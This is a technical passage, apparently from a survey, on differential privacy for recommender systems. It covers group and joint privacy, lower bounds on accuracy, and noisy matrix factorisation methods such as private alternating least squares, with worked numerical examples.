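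Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^0.1 × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^0.2 × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^11.6 × Pr[M(D₁₁₆) ∈ S].

The same steps give a limit of kε for any k interactions, a property called group privacy. For this listener the limit is 11.6, so the output can multiply an observer's odds that the listener is in the data by at most e^11.6, or about 109,000. An observer who started with a probability of one in a million could end up at almost 10%, and one who started at 10% could end up at 99.99%.

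If δ isn't zero, it grows even faster than ε, because each deletion adds another δ multiplied by the factors from all the deletions before it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per interaction, δ adds up to slightly more than 1 after 116 deletions, and any algorithm satisfies a guarantee with δ = 1. A service could truthfully report those per-interaction values even though this calculation gives the listener no guarantee about the history as a whole.

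How close an observer gets to the limit of 11.6 depends on what the service publishes. Suppose it publishes the total number of listener–artist pairs in its records, with Laplace noise of scale 10. One interaction changes the total by 1, so ε is 0.1 per interaction. But our listener changes the total by 116, which is far more than the noise can hide. Half the time, the published figure shifts the observer's odds by the full factor of 109,000. Suppose instead that the service publishes a separate listener count for each artist, with the same noise added to each count. The interaction-level ε is still 0.1 and the limit for the history is still 11.6, but reaching the limit is extremely unlikely because all 116 noise values would need to have the same sign. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by only 0.56, enough to take a belief of 50% to about 64%.

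Interaction-level privacy also gives the most active users the weakest guarantee. At ε = 0.1 per interaction, the user-level ε is at most 1 for someone with ten interactions and 100 for someone with a thousand. *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features* (2023) adopts user-level privacy because the risk of leakage compounds with the number of ratings. To give our listener a user-level ε of 1 by group privacy alone, the engineer would have to reduce ε per interaction to 1/116, or about 0.009.

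A privacy guarantee for a "user" may cover only one visit. *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) points out that research on recommenders that learn from one visit at a time usually defines privacy as if every visitor were a different person. If a shop's customers come back every week, that definition protects only a single visit, and the protection for all of a customer's visits together has to be worked out with the group-privacy calculation.

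### Who may see the list

Ordinary user-level differential privacy cannot hold at a small ε for a list that reflects its recipient's taste. Suppose the unit of privacy is Ana's whole history and the protected output includes her own list. A dataset in which she plays only jazz is then a neighbour of one in which she plays only metal, so a small ε requires the probability that she gets a jazz album to be nearly the same in both. But if the list reflects her taste, that probability is high in the first dataset and low in the second, which is possible only if ε is large.

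*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) considers a case with two products, where each person wants one and has no use for the other. If everyone gets the right product with probability p, then a person with the opposite preference gets that product with probability 1 − p, and differential privacy requires p ≤ e^ε(1 − p). The recommender can therefore be right at most 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, and at most 73% at ε = 1.

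A large catalogue lowers the accuracy that the guarantee allows. Suppose Ana's favourite could be any of 1,000 artists and the service recommends one. It must recommend each of the other 999 with at least e^−ε times the probability it would use if that artist were her favourite. The chance of recommending the right artist is therefore at most e^ε/(e^ε + 999), which is 0.27% at ε = 1. To be right 90% of the time, the service would need an ε of about 9.1.

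A designer can avoid the contradiction by dropping any one of the conditions. With interaction-level privacy, the list can reflect Ana's history as a whole, as long as no single play changes it much. A chart of popular artists meets a user-level guarantee because it doesn't reflect her taste in particular. The designer can also exclude Ana's own list from the output that the guarantee covers, on the grounds that she already knows what she likes.

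That is the idea of joint differential privacy. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced it for a system that privately suggests an action to each player in a game, where the best suggestion for a player could reveal a lot about that player. Let M(D) be the collection of all users' outputs, and let M(D)₋ᵢ be the same collection without the output for user i. M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every user i, every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in user i's data, and every set S of possible outputs for the other users,

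Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

"Joint" means that the definition limits what everybody else could learn about Ben by pooling all their recommendations, which is stronger than limiting what each of them could learn alone. Kearns and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even if all the other players conspire against one player, provided he doesn't publish the suggestion he received.

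One simple way to build such a system is the billboard model, as Hsu and colleagues call it. The server computes a result from everyone's data under ordinary user-level differential privacy and posts it where all users can read it. Each user then combines the posted result with their own exact data.

Suppose a music service publishes a vector of two numbers for each artist, having added enough noise during training to make the whole set of vectors differentially private. Coltrane's is (2, 1), Björk's is (0, 2) and Fela Kuti's is (1.5, 1). Ana has given Coltrane 5 stars and Björk 2, and her phone computes a vector whose inner products with theirs match those ratings. That vector is (2, 1), because 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2. Her predicted rating for Fela Kuti is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4 stars. If she had given Coltrane only 1 star, her vector would have been (0, 1) and the prediction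 1 star. Her recommendations respond fully to her own ratings because nobody has added noise to those ratings.

To see why this protects Ben, suppose his entire history changes. The ratings on everyone else's phones stay the same, so their recommendations can change only if the posted vectors do. For any set S of recommendations the others might receive, a fixed set of posted vectors leads to S. Ordinary differential privacy limits how much Ben can change the probability of that set of vectors, so the same limit applies to the probability of S. The same argument applies to every user, which proves joint differential privacy with the same ε and δ. Ana's phone does go back to her exact ratings, which the post-processing rule normally forbids, but joint differential privacy still holds because only Ana receives the result.

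Hsu and colleagues count Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov's 2009 private recommender as an early example of the billboard model. *Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021) uses the same division for matrix factorisation. The server can do the last step itself, as long as it sends the result only to Ana.

Joint differential privacy doesn't protect Ana from someone who sees her recommendations. If she posts a screenshot of them, ε doesn't limit what a stranger can learn about her taste, though it still limits what the screenshot reveals about Ben. The definition also doesn't protect either of them from a company that keeps all the true histories on its server.

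Moving the history to the user's device doesn't fully solve that last problem, because the company may still need to know what the device recommended. A streaming service has to pay for each play, and an advertising platform has to charge for each advertisement shown. Laro, Chen and colleagues at Apple argue in *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) that such a company cannot legally add noise to the counts that determine payments. They add the noise to the choice of item instead. The device scores the candidates using the private history, picks one partly at random, and reports exactly which one it picked.

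One method is randomised response. When the device chooses among *a* candidates, it picks the one with the highest score with probability e^ε/(*a* − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At ε = 5, it picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates 94% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 only 13% of the time. It helps if the server first shortens the list using information that isn't personal, such as the time of day or each item's overall popularity. This ε limits what a single choice reveals about the user's history. Twenty choices from the same history could have a total ε of 100, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the user does next, such as clicking on the item or turning it off.

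Someone might also intercept a recommendation on its way to the user. *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommender Systems* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the best policy for a seller who wants to guard against this. The seller ranks the products by the customer's preferences and sets a threshold, then recommends every product above it with the same high probability and every product below it with the same low one.

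This policy improves on always favouring the single best product. With 1,000 products, ε = 5 and the largest ratio that ε allows between the two probabilities, a threshold after the first product gives the 13% chance of recommending the favourite calculated above. A threshold after the hundredth gives a 94% chance of recommending something from the customer's top hundred. The better threshold depends on how quickly the customer's interest declines down the ranking. Fu and colleagues also find that when prices are fixed, privacy leaves customers worse off because they get poorer matches. When retailers set their own prices, customers may lose or gain, since accurate recommendations can also push prices up. The seller in this model still learns customers' preferences from their personal data, so the policy protects customers only from the eavesdropper.

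### Inferences that remain possible

Suppose a music service predicts its listeners' gender from the artists they play. Training the model with a small user-level ε would not prevent this, because the model can learn the pattern from other listeners. If 8,000 of the 10,000 fans of a singer in the training data are women, anyone who sees a new listener, Ema, play that singer can guess with 80% confidence that Ema is a woman. Adding her to the training data would raise the proportion only to 8,001 out of 10,001, or 80.002%.

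As in the example of smoking and lung cancer, differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds, which here is the difference between those two figures. Kearns and colleagues describe it as a measure of the worst harm a person can suffer by allowing the use of their data, compared with not providing it. A model trained without Ema's data would make the same guess, so keeping her data out of training wouldn't help her, but hiding her plays from the service would.

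Ema could reply that she doesn't care how the company learned her gender. She didn't disclose it, and she may not want the company to know it. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, take such complaints seriously but don't treat every inference as a violation, since a recommender has to infer preferences to work. In their view, an inference raises a privacy concern when it is sensitive and goes beyond what the task needs or what the user would reasonably expect, especially if the company keeps it, uses it for something else or uses it against the user.

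The reply is a good reason not to equate differential privacy with privacy in general, though it doesn't expose a mistake in the definition. The guess that a Coltrane fan will like Fela Kuti and the guess that a certain singer's fan is a woman both come from patterns across many people. A method that blocked all such guesses couldn't recommend anything. Whether a guess is welcome depends mainly on its subject and its use, and ε depends on neither. Salha-Galvan and Xu distinguish the claim that a model is differentially private from the claim that a system protects its users' privacy. A company needs other evidence for the second claim, such as limits on which traits it predicts and how long it keeps the predictions. Noise may make a prediction of gender less accurate, but the size of that effect can only be found by experiment.

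Other people's records can also reveal Ema's. The definition compares the real dataset with one that lacks Ema's record, but if she and her flatmate listen to the same albums together every evening on separate accounts, the flatmate's record would still show what Ema played. If only these two accounts are linked, group privacy gives a limit of 2ε for the pair. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the harder example of an infectious disease, where one person's illness may affect everybody's records. The definition would then have to compare the real dataset with an empty one to exclude every effect of that illness, and a release that had to look much the same with no data would be useless.

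Alternative definitions, including one called Pufferfish, measure how much an observer with certain prior beliefs would learn about a person. Their weakness is that two releases that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose the observer regards Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's answers to a yes-or-no question as independent coin tosses. Learning that Ana and Ben gave an odd number of yeses reveals nothing about any one person's answer, and neither does learning that all three gave an even number. Together, the two facts reveal that Chloe said yes. Bai and colleagues prove that making Pufferfish budgets add up reliably requires conditions much like those of differential privacy. For a service that constantly updates its recommendations, this is a strong reason to keep differential privacy despite its gaps.

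### How much accuracy any private recommender must lose

A better algorithm can reduce the accuracy lost to privacy, but only down to a limit. Two theoretical papers that calculate such limits seem to differ on how serious they are.

The pessimistic paper is *Personalized Social Recommendations* (2011), by Ashwin Machanavajjhala, Aleksandra Korolova and Atish Das Sarma. They consider a network that makes one suggestion to one user, such as a new friend, using only the links between people. The unit of privacy is a single link. In their experiments they protect only links that don't involve the recipient, because the recipient already knows the others. They measure accuracy as the expected score of the suggestion divided by the best possible score. The score might be the number of friends that the recipient and the suggested person have in common.

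The proof that privacy limits the accuracy of friend suggestions uses group privacy. Suppose the network usually suggests someone who shares many friends with Ana. Only a few people do, while millions share none, so some stranger must have a tiny probability of being suggested. If we add links between that stranger and Ana's friends until the stranger shares more friends with her than anyone else does, an accurate recommender should suggest the stranger often. But t new links can multiply the stranger's probability by at most e^(tε), which is far too little when t and ε are small.

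To put numbers on this, let n be the number of candidates and k the number whose score is more than 1 − c times the best one. Then

accuracy ≤ 1 − c(n − k) / (n − k + (k + 1)e^(εt)).

Machanavajjhala and colleagues give the example of a network of 400 million people, of whom 100 score more than 1% of the maximum (c = 0.99). Changing 150 links would make a poor candidate the best one. At ε = 0.1, no algorithm can guarantee an accuracy above 0.46. If changing ten links were enough, as it might be for someone with few friends, ε would have to be about 1.5 to allow the same accuracy.

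They also calculated the limit for real networks, scoring candidates by common neighbours. In a sample of Twitter with 96,403 accounts, at ε = 1, no private algorithm can reach an accuracy of 0.03 for 95% of users. At ε = 3, the limit was still below 0.3 for 79% of users. Limits were higher in a network of votes from Wikipedia's administrator elections, which has nearly three times as many links per member, but at ε = 1 the limit was still below 0.4 for at least 30% of users. People with few connections get the least accurate suggestions, though they probably need suggestions most.

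Gilbert, Liu and Yu (2015), in *On Differentially Private Online Collaborative Recommendation Systems*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Their model resembles a news site. In each of T rounds a few new articles appear, every voter votes for one, and the site recommends one to a client, who then reports whether they liked it. The privacy guarantee covers everything a voter did in all the rounds. It doesn't cover the client, because the voters receive nothing from the system. The paper measures quality by how many recommended articles the client dislikes.

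The outcome depends on the number of peers, P, where a peer is a voter who shares the client's taste. In the simplest version, the client likes exactly one article per round and the peers always vote for it. Gilbert and colleagues prove that in this version, every private algorithm makes at least ½Te^(−Pε) bad recommendations on average in the worst case.

The proof uses two clients who agree in every round except one, in which the first likes article A and the second likes article B. Each has P peers. With all 2P peers voting, the site can't yet tell the two clients apart, so it recommends B to either of them with the same probability p. Removing one of the second client's peers can reduce the probability of B by a factor of at most e^ε, so after all P are removed, the first client still gets the unwanted B with probability at least pe^(−Pε). By the same reasoning, the second client gets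 the unwanted A with probability at least (1 − p)e^(−Pε) once the first client's peers are gone instead. Since p and 1 − p can't both be below ½, one of the clients gets the wrong article with probability at least ½e^(−Pε). Repeating the argument for each round produces a client who gets the wrong article with at least this probability in every round.

The table applies both formulas to a range of budgets. The first column of results uses the network of 400 million people with t = 150. The second uses 10,000 rounds with two articles each and a client with 100 peers, where random choice would produce 5,000 bad recommendations.

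| ε | Social network: highest accuracy an algorithm can guarantee | News site: fewest bad recommendations in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1,839 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 34 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

In both settings the limit is severe when ε is small, but nearly disappears as ε rises through a narrow range. Below a certain ε, no algorithm does much better than chance. Slightly above it, the algorithm by Gilbert and colleagues comes within a logarithmic factor of the best quality possible without privacy. They therefore find little trade-off between quality and privacy. An engineer can't gain much privacy by accepting slightly worse recommendations, and must accept at least the minimum ε to do much better than chance.

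The two papers differ mainly in how much evidence supports each recommendation. On the news site, 100 peers all point to the same article, so the site can do without any one of them. It also has only a few articles to choose from, and it learns from the client's reactions. In the Twitter sample, there are about five links per account, the candidates include almost everyone in the network, and the recommender gets a single attempt. One link may then be a large part of the reason for a suggestion, and an algorithm that hides the link can't use it to make that suggestion. The choice of unit can't explain the disagreement, since the paper with the more favorable findings protects a voter's whole record, while the other protects only a single link.

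The hopeful result also has conditions that real listeners may not meet. In the general version, the minimum ε is proportional to (D + R + log T)/P, where D is the number of rounds in which the client likes more than one article and R is the number of times a peer may vote for something the client dislikes. If Ana likes several of the new songs in 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, she needs thousands of peers for ε to be close to 1. Someone with unusual tastes has few peers, so either their recommendations are poor or their privacy budget is large. People with unusual tastes are also the easiest targets for the attacks on related-items lists.

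The guarantees in both papers apply to one recipient at a time. If 1,000 clients each receive recommendations with ε = 0.1 and independent noise, and they all combine their recommendations, the limit on what they can learn about a voter rises to ε = 100. A billboard avoids this accumulation because everyone reads the same noisy information.

Leaving the recipient's own data out of the guarantee allows much better personalisation. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) studies an online shop that suggests a product to each visitor based on searches and past purchases, and learns from whether the visitor buys it. The shop's regret is the sales it loses compared with always making the best suggestion. Under ordinary differential privacy, regret grows in proportion to the number of visits, so the shop never learns to personalise. Under joint differential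 privacy, the paper's algorithm has regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so after 100 times as many visits, the average loss per visit is about a tenth of what it was. For a more general class of models, *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives an algorithm whose regret is the usual non-private amount plus a privacy term that shrinks as ε grows.

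Joint differential privacy can still make recommendations considerably worse when the items are scarce. If there is one hotel room and Ben gets it, Ana can tell from her own recommendation that he wanted it. Hsu and colleagues prove that no jointly private method can match people well with goods that exist in only a few copies each. Songs and films don't run out, so recommendations for them lose accuracy mainly because the system has to learn people's tastes from noisy data.

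More users can make up for that noise. Jain and colleagues prove that their jointly private method can predict the missing entries of a rating table with an error that shrinks towards zero, provided the number of users grows faster than the number of items to the power 5/4. For the best non-private method in their comparison, the number of users only has to grow faster than the number of items. With the 17,770 films in the Netflix Prize dataset, the first quantity is about 12 times the second. The formulas leave out constants and the effect of ε, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how many more users a private service would need.

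## Adding noise to statistics and matrix factorisation on a trusted server

Under central differential privacy, users trust the company with their true ratings. Its server computes with the exact data, adds noise as it does so, and releases only the noisy result, such as a set of item vectors. This helps accuracy because a single draw of noise can protect a statistic computed from thousands of people's data.

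The unit of privacy in this research ranges from the number of stars in one rating to all of a person's ratings.

### Noisy averages and a noisy covariance matrix

*Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Mironov and McSherry, 2009) splits several leading methods from the Netflix Prize into two phases. The learning phase computes statistics about the films from everyone's ratings and adds noise. The recommendation phase combines these noisy statistics with one person's ratings. Hsu and colleagues count this system as an early example of the billboard model.

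The server starts with averages, because removing the difference between popular and unpopular films leaves smaller numbers to protect. Berlioz, Friedman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Differential Privacy to Matrix Factorization*, reuse this step with small changes. For a film with n ratings, they calculate

average = (sum of its ratings + β × global average + Laplace noise) / (n + β).

Here β is the number of fictitious ratings added to each film, each equal to the noisy average over all films. On a scale from 1 to 5, one rating can change the sum by up to 4, so the noise has a scale of 4/ε. At ε = 0.1 the sum is off by 40 stars on average. Without fictitious ratings, this moves the average by 0.004 stars for a film with 10,000 ratings, but by 4 stars, the full width of the scale, for a film with ten. Adding ninety fictitious ratings to the smaller film would cut the error from the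 noise to 0.4 stars, but the film's own ratings would then make up only a tenth of its average.

The server subtracts these averages from the ratings, then subtracts each user's average, and clips the results to between −1 and 1. A rating 2.5 stars higher than expected therefore counts as only 1 star higher. Clipping loses some information, but it halves the noise because one rating can now change a sum by at most 2 instead of 4.

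The server next computes the covariance matrix, which records the extent to which the same people like the same films. For each pair of films, it multiplies each user's two centred ratings and adds up the products over all users. It then adds noise to every total. The Netflix catalogue has about 158 million pairs.

Very active users are a problem here. Someone with 200 ratings contributes to 200 × 200 = 40,000 cells of the matrix, and changing one of those ratings can alter 399 cells by a total of almost 800. For someone with 2,000 ratings, the total is almost 8,000. Liu, Wang and Smola (2015) point out in *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* that Mironov and McSherry gave active users less weight to deal with this. If the server divides each person's products by the number of films they rated, changing one rating changes the cells by less than 4 in total, however active the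 person is. Laplace noise with a scale of 4/ε is then enough for everyone.

That calculation protects one rating. If the person with 200 ratings leaves altogether, 40,000 cells can each change by at most 1/200. Those changes can add up to 200, far more than this Laplace noise can hide at the same ε. But their Euclidean length is at most 1, and Gaussian noise depends on that length, so the same weights would allow a user-level guarantee for this matrix with the same noise for everyone.

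Later papers disagree about what Mironov and McSherry's method protects. Liu and colleagues describe its published results as providing rating-level privacy, while Jain and colleagues list it among the few earlier methods that address user-level privacy.

Once the noisy matrix is public, ordinary methods can make predictions from it. A nearest-neighbour method can use it to find the most similar films. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the few patterns that account for most of the matrix and uses them as factors. By the post-processing rule, neither method uses any more of the privacy budget. Mironov and McSherry report that their private versions still beat Cinematch, Netflix's own recommender, which had an RMSE of about 0.95 stars.

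The method did much worse when Jain and colleagues tested its SVD version with a user-level budget. *Private Alternating Least Squares* reports that, on the 400 most-rated films in MovieLens 10M (ten million ratings by about 70,000 people), the method's predictions were less accurate than predicting the global average rating for every film. More users would not necessarily have helped, because the paper also cites a proof that the method's error need not shrink to zero as the number of users grows.

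### Four places to put the noise in a factorisation

Matrix factorisation learns the user and item vectors directly, and the server can add noise at several points. Berlioz and colleagues compare these points under a narrow definition of neighbouring datasets, which differ only in the number of stars one user gave one film. Both datasets still show that the user rated the film, so this ε doesn't limit what an observer can learn about which films somebody rated. Yet Narayanan and Shmatikov found that most Netflix subscribers' lists of films were distinctive even without the stars.

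The simplest option is to add Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to each centred rating once, clip the result to between −1 and 1, and run any ordinary factorisation. At ε = 1, the noise moves a centred rating of 0 outside that range 61% of the time before clipping. One noisy rating is therefore almost useless, but a popular film's vector depends on thousands of them, and their errors partly cancel.

Another option is to add noise during stochastic gradient descent, each time the algorithm measures a prediction error. Berlioz and colleagues have the algorithm go through the data five times, so each pass can use only a fifth of the privacy budget. The noise then has a scale of 10/ε, five times the scale of the noise added to the input ratings.

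The server can also use alternating least squares (ALS), which holds the item vectors fixed and solves for the best user vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. Berlioz and colleagues add noise to every solution. A vector needs less noise the more ratings it depends on, but most users have far too few ratings for the noise to be small. With their settings for MovieLens 10M and ε = 1 for this step, the noise for a user with 140 ratings, about the average, has an average length of more than 13. The algorithm limits the user's vector to a length of 0.4, so the noise hides almost all information about the user's taste. For a film with 10,000 ratings, the noise has a length of only about 0.2.

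The last option is to add noise to the vectors after an ordinary factorisation. Berlioz and colleagues didn't test this because a small change in the ratings can make training reach a quite different solution, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide the difference.

To compare the methods, they measured the ε at which each one became as accurate as two simple predictions made without noise. One is the film's average rating, which has an RMSE of 0.944 on MovieLens 10M. The other also adjusts for whether the user tends to rate high or low, and has an RMSE of 0.874. Ordinary ALS reaches 0.801.

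| Where the noise goes | ε needed to match film averages | ε needed to match film and user averages |
|---|---|---|
| Input ratings | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Gradients | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Alternating least squares | 0.6 | 6 |
| Film and user averages only, with no factorisation | 0.18 | Cannot beat them |

Adding noise to the input ratings works best once ε is large enough for factorisation to be worthwhile. On MovieLens 100K, which has only 943 users, factorisation with noisy input ratings needs an ε of 5 to match the film and user averages, and the other two factorisations need about 20.

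Even the ε of 2.1 gives weak protection to a whole history, because it applies to a single rating. By group privacy, the limit for all the star values of someone with 140 ratings is 294. For a service that wants a small ε for whole histories, the comparison is not useful, except perhaps as a reason to publish only averages.

Berlioz and colleagues also compared factorisation with Mironov and McSherry's nearest-neighbour method on MovieLens 1M. The neighbourhood method was more accurate at small ε, and factorisation at larger values. Their explanation is that the covariance matrix draws on thousands of ratings, whereas each of a user's factors depends on a few dozen (on average, 166 ratings for five factors).

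They acknowledge a second explanation for the neighbourhood method's lead. The method combines its noisy matrix with the user's exact ratings, while all their factorisations also add noise on the user's side. That difference may account for much of the lead. A fairer test would leave the noise out of each user's own vector, as the user-level methods below do.

### Drawing the vectors at random

Instead of computing the best vectors and adding noise, Liu and colleagues choose the whole set of vectors at random, in such a way that sets that fit the ratings better are more likely. If U stands for all the user vectors and V for all the item vectors, the probability of choosing them is proportional to

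exp(−ε × F(U, V) / 4B).

F is the total squared error over all ratings, plus a penalty on long vectors. B is the most that one user's ratings can add to F. Replacing one user's whole history changes F by at most 2B, so it changes this expression by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). To make the probabilities add up to 1, the server divides by the expression's total over all possible vectors, which can also change by a factor of up to e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which proves user-level privacy.

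The large value of B is a problem. Liu and colleagues keep at most 100 ratings per user for the Netflix data and allow prediction errors of up to 5 stars, so B is 100 × 5² = 2,500. At ε = 1, the server is then only 2.72 times as likely to choose one set of vectors as another whose total squared error is 10,000 higher. This preference is weak, given that even a small model with 16 factors requires the server to choose about 8 million numbers.

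Liu and colleagues therefore use values of ε up to 250 in their experiments. At 250, the output could multiply an observer's odds by a number with 109 digits. They concede that this may seem meaningless, but offer two defences. First, their tests on Yahoo music data use at most 200 ratings per user, so an ε of 250 per user corresponds to 1.25 per rating if all ratings have equal weight. Second, they estimate that a typical user loses only about a twenty-fifth as much privacy as in the worst case, which would be an ε of 10. Neither defence helps someone with unusual tastes who wants to protect a whole history.

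Nobody can draw directly from such a complicated distribution, so Liu and colleagues use a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It is gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise added to each step:

new vectors = old vectors − η × gradient of the error + noise with variance η.

The step size η shrinks over time. Early on, the gradient step is much larger than the noise, and the vectors move towards a good fit. Later the noise dominates, because its typical size is √η while the gradient step scales with η, which is much smaller than √η when η is small. The vectors then move randomly among good solutions, and after enough steps their values are approximately a draw from the right distribution.

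Because the sampling is only approximate, the guarantee has a δ of (1 + e^ε)d, where d is the distance between the actual distribution and the correct one. At ε = 250, d would have to be smaller than about 10⁻¹¹⁴ to make δ one in a million. Jain and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because they considered its privacy parameters unclear and knew of no analysis of how quickly the sampling gets close enough to the correct distribution. The ε of 250 may therefore understate the true privacy loss.

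### Protecting a whole history

For their own user-level method, Jain and colleagues adapted an optimisation algorithm called Frank–Wolfe, which builds up the table of predicted ratings one pattern at a time. Each round compares every user's ratings with the current predictions to get a list of errors. The server combines these lists into a matrix much like Mironov and McSherry's, adds Gaussian noise, and extracts the strongest pattern. The pattern might be that users whose predictions are too low for action films tend to have predictions that are too high for romances. The server publishes only this pattern. Each user's predictions then shift according to how well that user's own errors fit it. Joint differential privacy allows this last step to be done without noise.

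The noise matrix would have 316 million entries for the Netflix catalogue. Jain and colleagues avoid generating it by finding the pattern through repeated multiplication and adding only 17,770 noise values at each step. They saw no loss of accuracy.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, with ε from 0.1 to 5 covering all of a user's ratings, the method was almost always more accurate than Mironov and McSherry's SVD and a private form of gradient descent. But the main tests on films and songs used only the 400 most-rated titles in each dataset, to keep the number of items far below the number of users. The researchers also kept at most 80 ratings per user in all but one of the real datasets.

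*Private Alternating Least Squares* extends user-level protection to a full catalogue. It alternates between users and items like the version by Berlioz and colleagues, but adds noise only to the items. Given the noisy item vectors, each user's vector is the exact solution for that user's own ratings. The server then updates the vector vⱼ of item j by

vⱼ = (λI + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ + Gⱼ)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢⱼuᵢ + gⱼ).

Both sums run over the users who rated the item. User i has the vector uᵢ and gave the item the rating rᵢⱼ. The matrix uᵢuᵢᵀ contains the pairwise products of the vector's entries, and λI is the penalty on long vectors. Gⱼ and gⱼ are a matrix and a vector of Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is the ordinary least-squares solution.

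With only one factor, the update becomes a fraction. Suppose there is no penalty, and everyone who rated a film has u = 1 and rated it 0.8 stars above average. Without noise, a film with 10,000 raters gets 8,000/10,000 = 0.8, and a film with 50 raters gets 40/50 = 0.8. In the paper's MovieLens 10M experiment at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 315 in the numerator and 126 in the denominator. The popular film's value stays close to 0.8, but the other film's becomes (40 ± 315)/(50 ± 126), which could be almost any number.

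The noise can make the denominator negative, even though it estimates a sum of squares. In the full method, the noise can similarly give a matrix negative eigenvalues, which the server replaces with zero. The privacy proof doesn't depend on this correction, but the predictions were very inaccurate without it.

The server adds the same amount of noise for every item, whether 50 people rated it or 10,000. If the server added less noise for rarely rated items, the few people who rated them would lose their protection.

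### The price of limiting each person's influence

Someone who has rated 50 films affects 50 of these updates in every round. The standard deviation of the noise therefore has to grow with √(kT), where k is the number of ratings the server uses per person and T is the number of rounds. Private ALS keeps both small by using at most 50 ratings per person and running for two rounds on MovieLens 10M, compared with 15 for the ordinary version. Liu and colleagues note that such a cap on ratings also limits how much a malicious user can distort the recommendations.

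But discarding ratings itself reduces accuracy. With no noise, the cap raises the RMSE on MovieLens 10M from 0.785 to 0.812. At ε = 10 the private model reaches about 0.854, so the discarded ratings account for roughly 40% of the total increase in error.

Which ratings the server keeps also affects accuracy. The top 20% of films in MovieLens 10M have more than 85% of the ratings. Keeping 50 random ratings per person makes the imbalance worse, because people with few ratings mostly rate popular films and keep all their ratings, while the most active users lose many of theirs. In the paper's solution, the server publishes noisy counts of how many ratings each film has, then keeps each person's ratings for the 50 films with the lowest counts. At ε = 10, this lowers the RMSE from 0.870 to 0.854.

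For the rarest films, the server doesn't learn a vector and predicts the user's average rating instead. The smaller ε is, the more films it has to treat this way. The table shows the results, and its last column covers a separate test of ranked lists on MovieLens 20M. The non-private figure in that column is the best earlier result reported for ALS.

| ε per user | RMSE on MovieLens 10M | Films with their own vector, MovieLens 10M | Recall at 20 on MovieLens 20M |
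|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 5% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 0.873 | 40% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.853 | 50% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 0.837 | 60% | 34.4% |
| No privacy | 0.785 | 100% | 36.0% |

On the same dataset, Berlioz and colleagues got an error of 0.944 when they predicted ratings from film averages alone, and 0.874 from film and user averages. Comparing these with the errors in the second column suggests that private factorisation at ε = 1 does about as well as showing everyone the same film scores, and at ε = 5 only about as well as a prediction that ignores which kinds of film a person likes. The comparison is rough because the two papers divided the data differently and the averages had no noise.

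The ranked lists lose less accuracy. At ε = 1, recall is 87% of the non-private figure, even though the model learned vectors for only about 1,000 of the 20,108 films (5%). A small part of the catalogue is enough for good recall because most of what people watch is popular. Someone looking for obscure films would find these lists much less useful than the average recall suggests.

On the 400 most-rated films, private ALS has an RMSE 7% to 12% lower than the Frank–Wolfe method at the same ε. Jain and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by replacing one user's data, while *Private Alternating Least Squares* defines them by removing it, so the privacy guarantees at the same ε may differ by a factor of two. That can't explain the improvement, because private ALS at ε = 0.8 is more accurate than Frank–Wolfe at ε = 4.

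Private ALS also has a better theoretical guarantee. To halve the guaranteed error bound, the Frank–Wolfe method needs 32 times as many users, while private ALS needs only twice as many. However, the proof for private ALS assumes that people rate films at random, which they don't, since ratings are heavily concentrated on popular films.

The budgets in the table also exclude the privacy loss from choosing the model's settings. The researchers tried many settings for the cap, the number of factors, the penalties and the share of films to learn, and chose the best for each ε by checking the predictions against real ratings. Those ratings are people's data too, so the choice uses up some privacy. The paper acknowledges this omission and mentions a way to account for the loss. A company that tuned its system on its own users' data and reported only the ε of the final training run would be overstating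 their protection.

### Using public facts about the items

Noise reduces accuracy most for films with few ratings, but a service may have plenty of other information about them. A film's cast and genre are public and reveal nothing about the service's users, so the server can use them without adding noise. *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features* (2023) adds such information to private ALS.

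The method treats each fact as an extra, fictitious user. "Directed by James Cameron", for example, becomes a user who has rated all of Cameron's films and no others. The server factorises the table of real ratings and the table of facts together, with the same item vectors for both. The update for an item becomes

vⱼ = (Âⱼ + αA′ⱼ)⁻¹ (b̂ⱼ + αb′ⱼ),

where Âⱼ and b̂ⱼ are the noisy sums over real users from the previous formula, and A′ⱼ and b′ⱼ are the exact sums over the fictitious ones. The number α sets how much the public facts count.

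The value for the film with 50 raters was earlier calculated as (40 ± 315)/(50 ± 126). If similar films have a value of about 0.7, and the public facts count for as much as 1,000 raters, the calculation becomes (740 ± 315)/(1,050 ± 126). This gives about 0.7, give or take 0.3, which is still imprecise but no longer meaningless. The film with 10,000 raters moves only from 0.8 to 0.79 because its own ratings outweigh the public facts.

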